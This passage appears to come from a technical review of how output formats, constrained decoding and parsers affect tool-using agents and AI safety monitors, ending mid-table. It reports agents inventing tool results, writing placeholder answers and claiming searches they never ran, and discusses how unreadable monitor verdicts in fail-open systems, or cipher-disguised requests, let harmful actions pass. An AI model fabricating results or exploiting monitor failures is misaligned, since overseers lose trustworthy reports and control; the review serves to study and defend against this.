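Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, newer closed models that Lee and colleagues tested, each scored slightly higher on average when asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing the format could still lower scores. On mathematics, GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.2 points under a JSON mask but lost 59.4 under an XML mask. It filled some answer fields with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

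Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that such models seem immune only because the tasks are too easy for them. Fan requested a long, nested JSON record in the prompt, without a mask, and compared the results with ordinary step-by-step answers.

| Model | Test | Ordinary answer | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | hard mathematics | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | hard mathematics | 88.7% | 52.5% |
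| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | hard mathematics | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | competition mathematics | 96.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so its 28-point loss is weak evidence about current ones. Haiku's loss came mostly from the token limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON replies. With a limit four times as high, it scored 84.0%. Opus solved seven fewer of the 133 problems, a drop that isn't statistically significant on its own.

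The result for Sonnet is also shaky. Two later runs with the long schema scored 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in Anthropic's service. The effect of schema size seems clearer. In one series of tests, Haiku scored 90.3% when the JSON had a single reasoning field beside the answer, and 55.3% with the long record. Lee and colleagues used simpler schemas, which may be why they found no loss for Haiku.

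### Reason first, format second

The usual remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to produce any structure. In two-pass generation, the model first answers in ordinary prose. A second call then rewrites that answer in the required format, with the mask switched on.

For the open-weight models, Lee and colleagues found that the second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly reduced it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. Extended thinking, in which the model writes hidden reasoning before its visible reply, raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average but significantly reduced it in 11 comparisons. Using two passes also partly restored the quality of longer writing, while extended thinking did not.

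A model can reason and format its answer in a single reply. Fan told models to think in prose and then convert the result to JSON, which recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version in which the engine applies the mask only after the model finishes reasoning and produces a particular token. This added fewer than 15 tokens, whereas two-pass generation roughly doubles token use.

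A model can solve far fewer problems when the interface leaves it no room to reason. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini, an old model, to answer through a function call, the model wrote only the arguments and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% when it answered in prose.

The two-pass method can use a different model for each pass. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to extract answers that smaller models had written. A team could similarly use an unmodified model to format the output of a quantised or steered one, although the unmodified model could only copy any mistakes already in the prose.

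### A schema that blocks tool calls

Masking can also stop an agent from using its tools. Li, Zhang and Lv noticed this in a working business agent and then tested seven models on tasks that needed outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate (*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026).

With tools available and no schema for the final answer, every model called a tool in every run. When the researchers also enforced a schema, the six open-weight models never called a tool, though GPT-5.4 mini still did in every run. Each condition had only five runs, but a change from every run to none is too large to be chance.

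Li and colleagues traced the cause for Qwen's tool-call format in SGLang, a serving engine. A Qwen tool call opens with a tag that begins with `<`, but the grammar for the final answer required a JSON object from the first token. The mask therefore blocked the tag at every step, whatever probability the model gave it.

The mask acts after the model has computed its scores, which also explains why other remedies failed. Setting the service to require a tool call made no difference, and neither did any of four kinds of fine-tuning. The mask is enough to explain the Qwen models' missing calls, but Li and colleagues didn't trace the other formats. They suggest that models may also prioritize the schema over the action.

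The replies often fitted the schema. One model filled the field for a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", although it had not run a search. Some replies set `need_search` to true and ended there, and others contained empty lists.

Running the agent in two passes also fixed this. The agent first used its tools without a schema, then wrote its final answer under the schema without tools. It again used tools in 100% of sessions, making five to eight calls in each, and its answers still fitted the schema. However, the first pass did not constrain the tool calls, so a modified model could still write malformed ones. An alternative is a grammar that permits either a complete tool call or a final answer at each turn. GPT-5.4 mini's results show that an interface can support both tool use and a schema for the final answer.

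The opposite design, a grammar that permits only tool calls, forces the model to call a tool even when none fits the request.

### What masking does for a damaged model

Masking helps a modified model most when it still has the right content but gets the form wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) shows this effect in five small unmodified models. They produced valid output on 11 to 14 of 14 tasks without masking, and on all 14 with it. In one task, two models wrote the prices on a receipt as strings, such as `"4.98"`. The mask forced them to write numbers, and every value was then right.

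Other failures remained even when the output was valid. The smallest Qwen model was supposed to search the web and send an email, but it called only the search tool, with or without the mask. Under the mask, a one-billion-parameter Llama model made both calls and received a perfect score, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

A broken quotation mark shows how masking can turn damage to the format into damage to the content. Suppose a quantised model leaves out the mark after Paris and writes a comma. A comma is legal inside a string, so the mask allows it. The next quotation mark, which should open the name `unit`, closes the city instead. The grammar then requires another comma before the next field, and the finished call is:

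```
{"city":"Paris,","unit":"celsius"}
```

The parser accepts this, and the weather service receives a city called "Paris," with a comma in its name.

Wang and Bagci's figures for tool calls suggest that, roughly, a strict parser would have caught 68 of every 100 new errors in their damaged models, and about 53 of those 68 were otherwise correct calls. If masking fixed all 53, only about 47 errors would remain, but the parser would catch none of them.

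The actual rescue rate may be lower. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured tool calls from an unmodified Qwen3-8B with and without masking. Masking raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. If masking left the already valid calls unchanged, about two-thirds of the repaired calls still had the wrong function or arguments but no longer failed visibly. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote only valid calls, and masking didn't improve their accuracy.

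The same concern applies to steering. A mask could have made most of Panahi's broken outputs parse without restoring the information the model had failed to extract.

No study discussed here measures this effect directly by running a quantised, pruned or steered model and its original, each with and without masking. Rasymas and Kvedaras came close with compressed models, but they used masking on some tasks and not on others. Li and colleagues used masking with fine-tuned models but recorded only whether the models called tools.

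*STAGE* compares masking with fine-tuning as ways to improve Qwen3-4B. For the original model, masking raised the share of outputs that matched their schema from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the extracted values fell from 69.1% to 66.9%. Fine-tuning improved both.

A direct test could also record how much probability the mask removes at each step, which is 1 − Z, or 0.74 in the centigrade example. If this amount rises after quantisation, the model has become less likely to follow the required format without the mask, even though every masked output still parses.

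## What happens to an agent when a tool call fails to parse?

A tool call that fails to parse does no harm by itself, because no tool has run. Any harm depends on how the scaffold responds. The table lists the usual responses.

| Scaffold's response | What the user sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the error so the model can retry | a delay, sometimes a long loop | the model repeats the broken call |
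| Repairs the text and runs the call | nothing unusual | the tool does something the model didn't intend |
| Treats the text as an ordinary message | raw JSON, or a confident answer | the task ends although no tool ran |
| Drops the call | nothing | later steps assume that the tool ran |
| Stops | an error message or a crash | the work stays half finished |

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bug reports from four agent projects: Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. In 49 of them, the model's output didn't match the template its parser expected. These led to 21 crashes, 19 silent errors, 7 visible error messages and 2 retry loops. The outcome depended heavily on the software. In LangChain, 18 of 23 mismatches caused a crash, while in CrewAI, 8 of 16 caused a silent error. Users had to notice a problem before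 they could report it, so the counts probably understate the silent errors.

### Stopping

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an exception when a model writes malformed JSON or calls a tool that doesn't exist. In *Empty shell commands when mixed shell tool with function tools*, a developer got this exception because the model had sent a shell call with no commands.

Stops are easy to notice but can be hard to diagnose. In a bug report from August 2026, *HTTP 400 after invalid browser_tabs tool call*, an agent requested a browser action that wasn't on the tool's list. The log recorded the invalid action, but the run ended with a generic message about an invalid argument. A stop can also ruin the rest of a session. Chen and colleagues describe a Gemini-CLI session in which the number of tool results didn't match the number of calls, and every later prompt produced the same error.

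*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes coding agents that stopped too soon, giving up after a temporary tool failure. One model, Terra, gave up in 9 of the 15 runs where the editor failed first, but in none of the 87 where the shell failed first. In four runs across the models tested, the agent tried the editor again. All four runs produced a patch, and three of the patches passed the tests.

### Finishing without running the tool

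Many agent loops end when a reply contains no tool call, so the scaffold can treat an unparsed call as the final answer. A LangChain user reported this in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. On questions that needed about five or more tool calls, the model sometimes wrote a raw call that the parser missed, which ended the run early. The trading-code agent described earlier stalled for a similar reason. In these cases the user can at least see that something is wrong.

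The failure is much harder to notice when the model writes a call and an answer in the same reply. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The parser gave priority to any line beginning "Final Answer", so it accepted the answer and ignored the call. The user then received a plausible temperature or an appointment confirmation that no tool had produced.

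Agents reported tool results without running a tool in 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The commercial models ran no tool in 469 runs, and in 462 of these they had written a tool request together with a final answer. The quantised Bielik model, by contrast, often answered without attempting a call.

Most of the models are old, but a newer model could also trigger this failure because it comes partly from the parser's rule. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this scaffold and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. Setting the engine to stop generating after the action should help, although *AgentRobustBench* cites a bug report in which a model kept generating despite such a setting and wrote the tool's response itself.

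### Calls that disappear

A scaffold can also run part of a reply and silently skip the rest. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes this fault in ToolMaze, a benchmark for agents whose tools fail. When a model wrote several calls in one reply, the scaffold ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the history. The model then continued as if all the calls had run. The researchers changed the scaffold to store each reply only up to its first call and reran the affected tests.

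If an agent writes one call to book a new flight and another to cancel the old one, and only the first runs, the user pays for two flights. LangChain's standard agent catches some of these cases by raising an error if the history contains a tool call without a matching result, according to *INVALID_CHAT_HISTORY*.

### How much do retries help?

Suppose an agent needs 50 tool calls and each has a 99% chance of parsing. Without retries, the chance that all 50 parse is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the scaffold allows one retry per call, the chance becomes:

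```
P(unbroken run) = (1 − p × r)^50
```

Here p is the chance that the first attempt fails to parse, and r is the chance that the retry fails too. The result depends mostly on r.

| Chance that the retry also fails | Unbroken runs if 99% of first attempts parse | Unbroken runs if 95% parse |
|---|---|---|
| 100%: the model repeats its error | 61% | 8% |
| 50% | 78% | 28% |
| The same as for a first attempt | 99.5% | 88% |

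The last row assumes that the two attempts are independent. Under greedy decoding they usually aren't, because the same prompt normally produces the same reply. Caching replies has the same effect. A systematic error such as envelope collapse may also recur on a retry with random sampling.

Adding a failed call to the prompt can make small models more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the prompt. Most of the increase came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of the error message's content.

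Gumaan then let a half-billion-parameter Qwen model work on 24 tasks with greedy decoding. With the usual history, which includes failed attempts, 31% of the model's failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. Deleting the failed attempt raised this to 80%, because it restored the prompt that had caused the error. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure lowered it to 16%, and blocking the failed text during decoding lowered it to 8%. Neither of these last two changes helped the model solve more tasks.

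Larger models may respond differently. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the failed call in the history and added a user message with the error and a sentence of advice, such as to call the tool again with a corrected value. On ToolMaze, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models of 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32–70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, which included silent faults. These experiments mostly concern tool failures, but the advice for a correctable error also fits a malformed call.

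A very short error message can be enough to stop a model from calling tools that don't exist. *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn* reports that a one-line structured reply reduced Qwen3's calls to invented tools from 14 in 973 to none in 945.

Popular frameworks offer ways to return errors. Woo and colleagues list a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance, LangChain components that handle errors and retries, and an OpenAI function that turns a tool's exception into a message to the model. In Claude Code, developers can add context after a failure. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these.

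Blind retries can duplicate writes. If a payment call times out, for example, the payment may already have gone through. A parse failure is safer to retry because the broken call never reached the tool, but the scaffold still has to avoid rerunning any valid calls from the same reply.

### When is it safe to repair a call?

Some repairs don't change the data. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small language models into a phone app, reports that most early replies put valid JSON inside a code fence, which a program can remove. The models also translated field names, writing `dicas` where the app expected the English word `hints`, and fixing that requires guessing what the name means.

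*GutenOCR* (2026), a system that reads documents, uses json_repair to fix the punctuation, then treats any field whose name contains "text" or "label" as the text. This loose matching is reasonable when each record has only a text field and a position. A similar rule for the word "account" in a payment call could confuse `from_account` with `to_account`.

Narrow repairs may be enough for a model that usually gets the format right. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), where models played a game as hider or seeker, the program accepted a malformed reply only if it contained one complete field with the final action. One set of tests needed this repair in 24 of 5,000 decisions. In another test, the program chose a random move when a reply was incomplete, which would be reckless in a payment system.

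These studies don't measure how often a repaired tool call differs from the one the model intended. The closest evidence comes from *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), which changed tools' schemas during its tests. Agents with repair rules recovered from about half of the resulting failures, but they violated more policies, and their overall success didn't improve.

A language model asked to make the repair can also break correct output. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), repair based on a model's own diagnosis broke 11.8% of formal specifications that had been correct, compared with 1.3% when an ordinary program diagnosed the errors. These rates don't apply directly to tool calls, because a scaffold normally repairs only calls that the parser has rejected.

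A wrong repair can lead to a wrong final answer. Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. When the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents rarely noticed the error and corrected it with another call. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a similar case in a factory system, where an agent invented an identifier and the query returned no rows. The agent concluded that no failures had been recorded and reported excellent quality. A repair program that guesses a missing identifier could cause the same mistake.

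Even a correct call can change between parsing and execution. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from real coding sessions on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time. Their fix either passes the text through a route that can't alter it or refuses the call and tells the agent why.

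A scaffold can safely repair a malformed tool call by removing a code fence or a stray comma, but it should return an error if the repair requires guessing a value, which tool to call, or the end of a truncated string. Returning an error matters most when the call would take an action that the user can't undo.

Another option is a simpler format. Johnson and colleagues found that models were more accurate with plain-language requests, in which they wrote YES or NO beside each tool's name, than with structured calls. However, the tools took no arguments, and the format may not explain the whole gain because the method also separated choosing a tool from writing the reply.

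### An unreadable reply is not a refusal

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) studied language models as interfaces to industrial controllers, the computers that run equipment such as mixing tanks. In one test, Mistral 7B translated requests into JSON commands. The requests included 132 hazardous ones, such as requests for a value outside the allowed range or attempts to bypass a protection. The researchers scored the replies without sending any commands to a machine.

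| Reply to a hazardous request | Number |
|---|---|
| Proposed an action | 123 |
| Unreadable to the parser | 5 |
| Readable, but named no action | 3 |
| Explicit refusal | 1 |

Taukoor and colleagues count the five unreadable replies as issuing no command, but not as refusals. They report that the model proposed an action for 123 of 132 requests, or 93%. Leaving out the unreadable replies would raise this to 123 of 127, or 97%. Counting them as refusals would raise the number of refusals from one to six.

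All five parse failures came from the 35 requests for out-of-range values. The model proposed an action for the other 30 and explicitly refused none. Counting parse failures as refusals would have made the model seem to refuse one in seven of these requests, even though nobody knows what the five outputs were meant to contain.

This distinction matters for safety because a repair library, constrained decoding or a higher token limit could turn the same unparsed reply into a working command. The researchers corrected their own parser and raised a token limit before the reported runs. A modified model could also seem safer only because its commands no longer parse, but then it would probably fail on harmless requests too.

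When the researchers told the model to refuse unsafe requests, 23 of the 30 out-of-range commands disappeared. Parse failures can't explain that drop, because every reply to a hazardous request parsed.

Taukoor and colleagues also asked models to allow or deny a command. When Qwen 2.5 14B received the safety rules but not the machine's current state, it gave no clear verdict in 37 of 50 cases. Taukoor and colleagues count these missing verdicts as wrong answers, not as decisions to wait for more information. The prompt offered no option to defer, and with a higher token limit and fewer repeats, the model gave a verdict in every case.

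### Which failures let the agent continue on false information?

Agents are more likely to admit failure when a tool clearly denies access than when it returns incomplete data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents, using real files, databases and a local web server.

| Fault | Correct answer | Invented or wrong answer | Honest failure |
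|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents' behaviour depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled its failure. In one of the paper's runs, a tool returned only half of a sales table, and the agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

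These experiments tested faults in tools, not malformed calls, but they suggest that returning a parse error is safer than hiding it. A parse error shows that the call produced no result, whereas the model gets no warning if its call is dropped or wrongly repaired. Visible errors don't remove the risk, since agents still gave false answers in 15.3% of the runs where access was denied.

A separate check can catch some of these answers. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checked whether the main values in an answer appeared in any tool's output, recalculated some totals, and prompted the agent to correct problems. It raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. Gurram's monitor, which only stopped suspicious runs, worked less well. It stopped GPT-4o-mini after two tool errors, or if the model's answer contained a number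 no tool had returned. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of the 186 stopped tasks wrongly, fewer than the 130 expected if the monitor had stopped tasks at random.

An agent can also corrupt correct data after every tool call has succeeded. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this in a working travel agent. The model received real flight results and had to present them as a Markdown table, JSON or schema-constrained output. In all three formats, 11–13% of the cells were wrong, with errors such as changed times, shortened names and missing rows, and the system gave no error signal.

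The study covered 50 queries in four conditions. In the fourth, the software sent the flight records directly to the user's screen, so the model could not change them. This preserved all the data and was 3.8 times faster than the Markdown version. The model received a fixed instruction instead of the user's question, so the test measures how well it copied data, not how well it planned a trip.

Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, extended the test to 24 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the model rewrote the records at each turn, 45.7% of turns were fully correct, compared with 92.3% when the records bypassed the model. A turn with even one missing flight counted as wrong. In a separate test, the model's success rate fell from 83% with five flights to 6% with 100.

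The errors also carried over, because each corrupted table became the model's source for the next question. Bypassing the model and returning to the stored records each time prevented this. The model still had to turn each follow-up question into a filter, so it could misunderstand a request for afternoon departures and show the wrong selection of real flights.

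## What happens when a monitor's verdict cannot be read?

When a parser can't read a monitor's verdict, the software still has to permit or block the action awaiting approval, without knowing what the monitor concluded. This differs from an unreadable tool call, where no tool runs. How much harm an unreadable verdict does depends on whether the software permits or blocks actions by default, and on which verdicts can't be read.

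### Three ways to read a verdict

Many monitors write their verdict as JSON, and the software looks up one field:

```
{"verdict": "unsafe", "reason": "The command deletes the backups."}
```

A monitor's verdict can break in the same ways as a tool call. It can also fail without causing an error. For example, a reply of `{}` is valid JSON but contains no verdict. If the monitor is supposed to list violations and the program reads a missing list as an empty one, it will treat this reply as a finding of no violations.

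Other programs search the reply for a keyword. This works even if the monitor omits a bracket or adds a sentence of prose, but the search can find the wrong word. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) describe making this mistake in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether a small Qwen model kept its answers to trivia questions when a user objected. Their parser looked for CORRECT before INCORRECT. The second word contains the first, so the parser recorded every wrong answer as right.

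The pilot run produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT and none of INCORRECT, so the small model at first appeared to have answered every question correctly. Aamir and Bin Adil had already read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer, so they knew the verdicts could not all be right. Because the word INCORRECT contains CORRECT, they changed the parser to look for INCORRECT first and to match only whole words. They had saved the transcripts, so they only had to repeat the grading.

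The labels "safe" and "unsafe" have the same problem. A search for "safe" also matches "unsafe", which would let harmful actions through. Matching whole words helps, but the search is still unreliable, as these invented replies show.

| Monitor's reply | Search for "safe" first | Search for whole words |
|---|---|---|
| "unsafe" | safe | unsafe |
| "This is not safe." | safe | safe |
| "I can't discuss unsafe content." | safe | unsafe |

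In the last row, the monitor has refused to judge, but both searches find a verdict.

Software can also ignore the text and compare the probabilities the model gives to the label tokens. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, did this with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two guard models with downloadable weights. They ran each guard once over a prompt, compared the scores of the safe and unsafe labels at the position where the verdict should appear, and counted the prompt as blocked if the unsafe label scored higher. Because the guard writes nothing, punctuation errors cannot make its verdict unreadable.

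However, this comparison gives an answer even at the wrong position. One of the two guards produces two line breaks before its verdict. When Zhang and colleagues read the first position, the labels had almost no probability there, and the guard appeared to block nothing, although it actually blocked almost everything. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| Position | "safe" | "unsafe" | Result | Both labels together |
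|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | safe | 0.0008 |
| Verdict token | 0.04 | 0.95 | unsafe | 0.99 |

The last column shows the check that Zhang and colleagues now use. They add the probabilities of the two labels, average the sum over each run, and treat an average that isn't close to 1 as a format failure. The sum is Z in constrained decoding. A mask that allowed only the two labels would divide their probabilities by this sum, which would make the top row look like a confident "safe".

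A monitor in daily use should apply this check to every verdict, because an average of 0.95 could mean that the labels have all the probability on 95% of prompts and none on the rest.

The check also can't show whether the guard interpreted its input correctly. When Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests with ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100. Better parsing wouldn't recover these missed detections.

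### Permit or block?

A system fails open if it permits an action when its check returns no usable verdict. It fails closed if it blocks the action.

A hypothetical monitor checks 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Its verdicts are unreadable for 20% of the harmful actions and 5% of the benign ones. It flags 90% of the harmful actions whose verdicts are readable, and it never flags a benign action.

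```
harmful:  100 × 20%   = 20 unreadable, 80 readable
          80 × 90%    = 72 caught, 8 missed
benign:   9,900 × 5%  = 495 unreadable
```

| Result | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 72 | 92 |
| Harmful actions permitted | 28 | 8 |
| Benign actions blocked | 0 | 495 |

Failing closed stops 20 more harmful actions but blocks 495 benign ones, or about 25 for each extra harmful action it stops. That is worthwhile if the harmful actions would delete a company's database, but not if they would send a rude email. Users may also switch off a monitor that keeps blocking ordinary work.

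The software could instead hold the 515 actions with unreadable verdicts for a person to review, or pass them to another monitor. It could also rerun the first monitor, but this only helps if its failures are partly random.

A team that leaves unreadable verdicts out of its statistics would report that this monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. In a fail-open system, it actually catches 72%.

The overall rate of unreadable verdicts can be just as misleading. In the next table, that rate is always 515 in 10,000, and only the number of those verdicts that concern harmful actions changes.

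| Harmful actions with unreadable verdicts | Benign actions with unreadable verdicts | Harmful actions stopped, fail-open | Harmful actions stopped, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 515 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 495 | 72 | 92 |
| 50 | 465 | 45 | 95 |
| 100 | 415 | 0 | 100 |

About 5% of verdicts are unreadable in every row, but the number of harmful actions the fail-open system stops ranges from 90 to 0. An attacker who could reliably disrupt the monitor's reply would aim for the result in the bottom row. If the system fails closed, that attacker gains nothing from the disruption, except perhaps the ability to halt the agent's work.

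### How often are verdicts unreadable?

Unreadable verdicts can be extremely rare when the judge is capable and the format is simple. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade answers to cybersecurity questions and asked it for a JSON object with three fields. Over 486,620 grading calls, the JSON was valid 100.0% of the time for multiple-choice questions and 99.99% for open-ended ones.

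An older and smaller model did as well with a more tolerant parser. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge 72,620 replies to prompts about safety and security risks. The parser removed code fences, took the first JSON object it found and accepted some wrong field names. If that failed, it searched the text for one of the allowed labels. The parser recovered a label from every verdict. An unreadable verdict would have counted as a failure of the model that wrote the reply.

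Other judges failed much more often. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether replies to harmful requests were themselves harmful. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested four models as filters for what developers send to coding agents. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) had models use a written safety policy to judge records of agents at work. The table compares the results, although the studies counted failures differently.

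| Judge | Study | Failures | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Berriche and colleagues | under 0.01% | invalid JSON |
| GPT-4o mini | Broadwater | 0% | no label found by a tolerant parser |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Zhang | 4.6% | parse error |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Park and colleagues | 0% | invalid JSON |
| Ministral 8B | Park and colleagues | 0% | invalid JSON |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Park and colleagues | 10.1% | invalid JSON |
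| Llama 3.1 8B | Park and colleagues | 15.5% | invalid JSON |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Weng and colleagues | 18% of cases | malformed JSON in at least one run |

Model size doesn't explain this order, since Ministral 8B had no failures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had some. Gemini failed even though Weng and colleagues used a tolerant parser and allowed up to two retries. Their other three main judges returned a readable verdict on every call.

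Part of the cause may be that Weng and colleagues asked for JSON only in the prompt and didn't use constrained decoding. They wanted the same conditions for every judge, and the Gemini service accepted the JSON setting but still returned ordinary prose. A team that relies on such a setting should check that it has taken effect.

### Judges that fail in some languages

A monitor that works in English may stop working in another language. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge code comments that other models had written in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. The researchers translated the whole prompt into each language, including the JSON field names, and their parser translated the field names back.

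Most of the judges had low failure rates overall. But gpt-oss-20b gave unreadable replies to more than 20% of prompts, and LongCat Flash Chat failed unusually often in every language when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the unreadable replies contained malformed JSON, and others repeated the same text until they reached the token limit. Sometimes the judge refused the task and broke the schema.

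The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model was nearly perfect in most settings, but it often failed in Greek when prompted to reason step by step. With the same kind of prompt, more than 60% of its replies in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch were valid JSON with empty fields. A program that only checked whether the JSON was valid would have accepted them.

These judges assessed code comments, not dangerous actions. If a safety monitor failed in the same way on Dutch text and its software treated an empty reply as approval, it would catch fewer than 20% of harmful actions, however good its judgement was. A fail-closed system, which treats an empty reply as a rejection, would block more than 80% of everything written in Dutch. Users would quickly notice the blocking, but the missed detections might go unnoticed.

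### Do failures cluster on harmful cases?

The clearest reason to expect clustering is that many models refuse to discuss harmful material. A model asked to judge instructions for making a weapon might apologise and decline instead of writing "unsafe". Katzy and colleagues saw refusals even with ordinary code comments, so a monitor could plausibly refuse more often when the material is dangerous. They didn't test this, because they didn't choose any of their material for being harmful.

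Broadwater provides the best evidence against it. GPT-4o mini produced a recoverable label every time, even though the prompts covered subjects such as fraud, weapons and child abuse, and some of the replies gave harmful guidance. This evidence is somewhat weakened by the parser's last step, which could have counted a refusal such as "I can't assess harmful content" as a verdict because "harmful" was one of the allowed labels. Broadwater doesn't report how many of GPT-4o mini's outputs needed this step.

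Zhang offers weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' replies to 400 harmful requests, using 12 differently worded prompts. Parse errors occurred in 3.6–5.4% of judgements, depending on the prompt. Half of the prompts asked the judge to list and assess each claim in a reply, which makes the JSON longer, but these prompts didn't clearly produce more errors. Error rates varied more between the six models than between prompts, but the data don't show whether harmful replies caused more errors.

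None of these studies gives separate rates of unreadable verdicts for harmful and benign cases. The risk that unreadable verdicts cluster in one group is plausible but has no direct support. Measuring this would take little work, because most of the studies already had labelled cases and saved replies.

### How to count missing verdicts

Even without knowing what the missing verdicts would have been, a researcher can calculate how much they could matter. If a test contains n harmful cases, and the monitor catches k of them and gives unreadable verdicts on m, then the share it would have caught with every verdict readable lies between two bounds:

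```
lowest:   k / n
highest:  (k + m) / n
```

For the invented monitor, these bounds are 72% and 92%, which are also the shares of harmful actions that the fail-open and fail-closed systems stop. The 90% estimate from readable verdicts alone lies between the bounds, but it is right only if the missing verdicts resemble the readable ones.

Zhang mainly studied how far the judge's prompt could change a model's apparent safety. With DeepSeek V3's replies held fixed, rewording the prompt moved the share judged harmful from 13.3% to 37.5%. To test how much the treatment of parse errors mattered, Zhang recalculated the gap between the highest and lowest results with those errors left out, counted as safe, and counted as harmful.

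| Model whose replies were judged | Counted as safe | Left out | Counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| GLM-5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Mean of all six | 11.5 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

Counting the errors as safe changed almost nothing, while counting them as harmful more than doubled the swing for MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1. The safer a model is, the more its result depends on how missing verdicts are counted. For example, if 2% of readable replies are harmful and 4.6% of verdicts are missing, counting the missing ones as safe lowers the harmful share to 1.9%, but counting them as harmful raises it to 6.5%.

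The swing also understates how much counting parse errors as harmful changes the harmful share. If every prompt produced the same rate of parse errors, counting them would raise the highest and lowest results by nearly the same amount, and the swing would hardly change. So DeepSeek V3's stable swing doesn't mean its harmful share was equally stable.

These figures disagree with the paper's main results, so their exact sizes may be wrong. GLM-5 has a swing of 6.4 points here but 18.6 in the main results, and the mean is 11.5 here but 13.4 there. The general pattern still follows from the arithmetic.

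When more verdicts are missing, the choice of how to handle them can decide the result. Weng and colleagues reworded their safety policy in three ways that kept its meaning, then counted how often a judge's verdict changed. They subtracted the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is run twice, which was 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Gemini judged 300 cases, which should have given 900 comparisons between its verdicts under the original policy and under a reworded one. Unreadable replies to the original policy removed 55 cases, or 165 comparisons. Of the remaining 735 comparisons, 153 had an unreadable reply to the reworded policy, which left 582. The published rates imply that the verdict changed in about 51 of these.

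| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Comparisons | Changes above the background rate |
|---|---|---|
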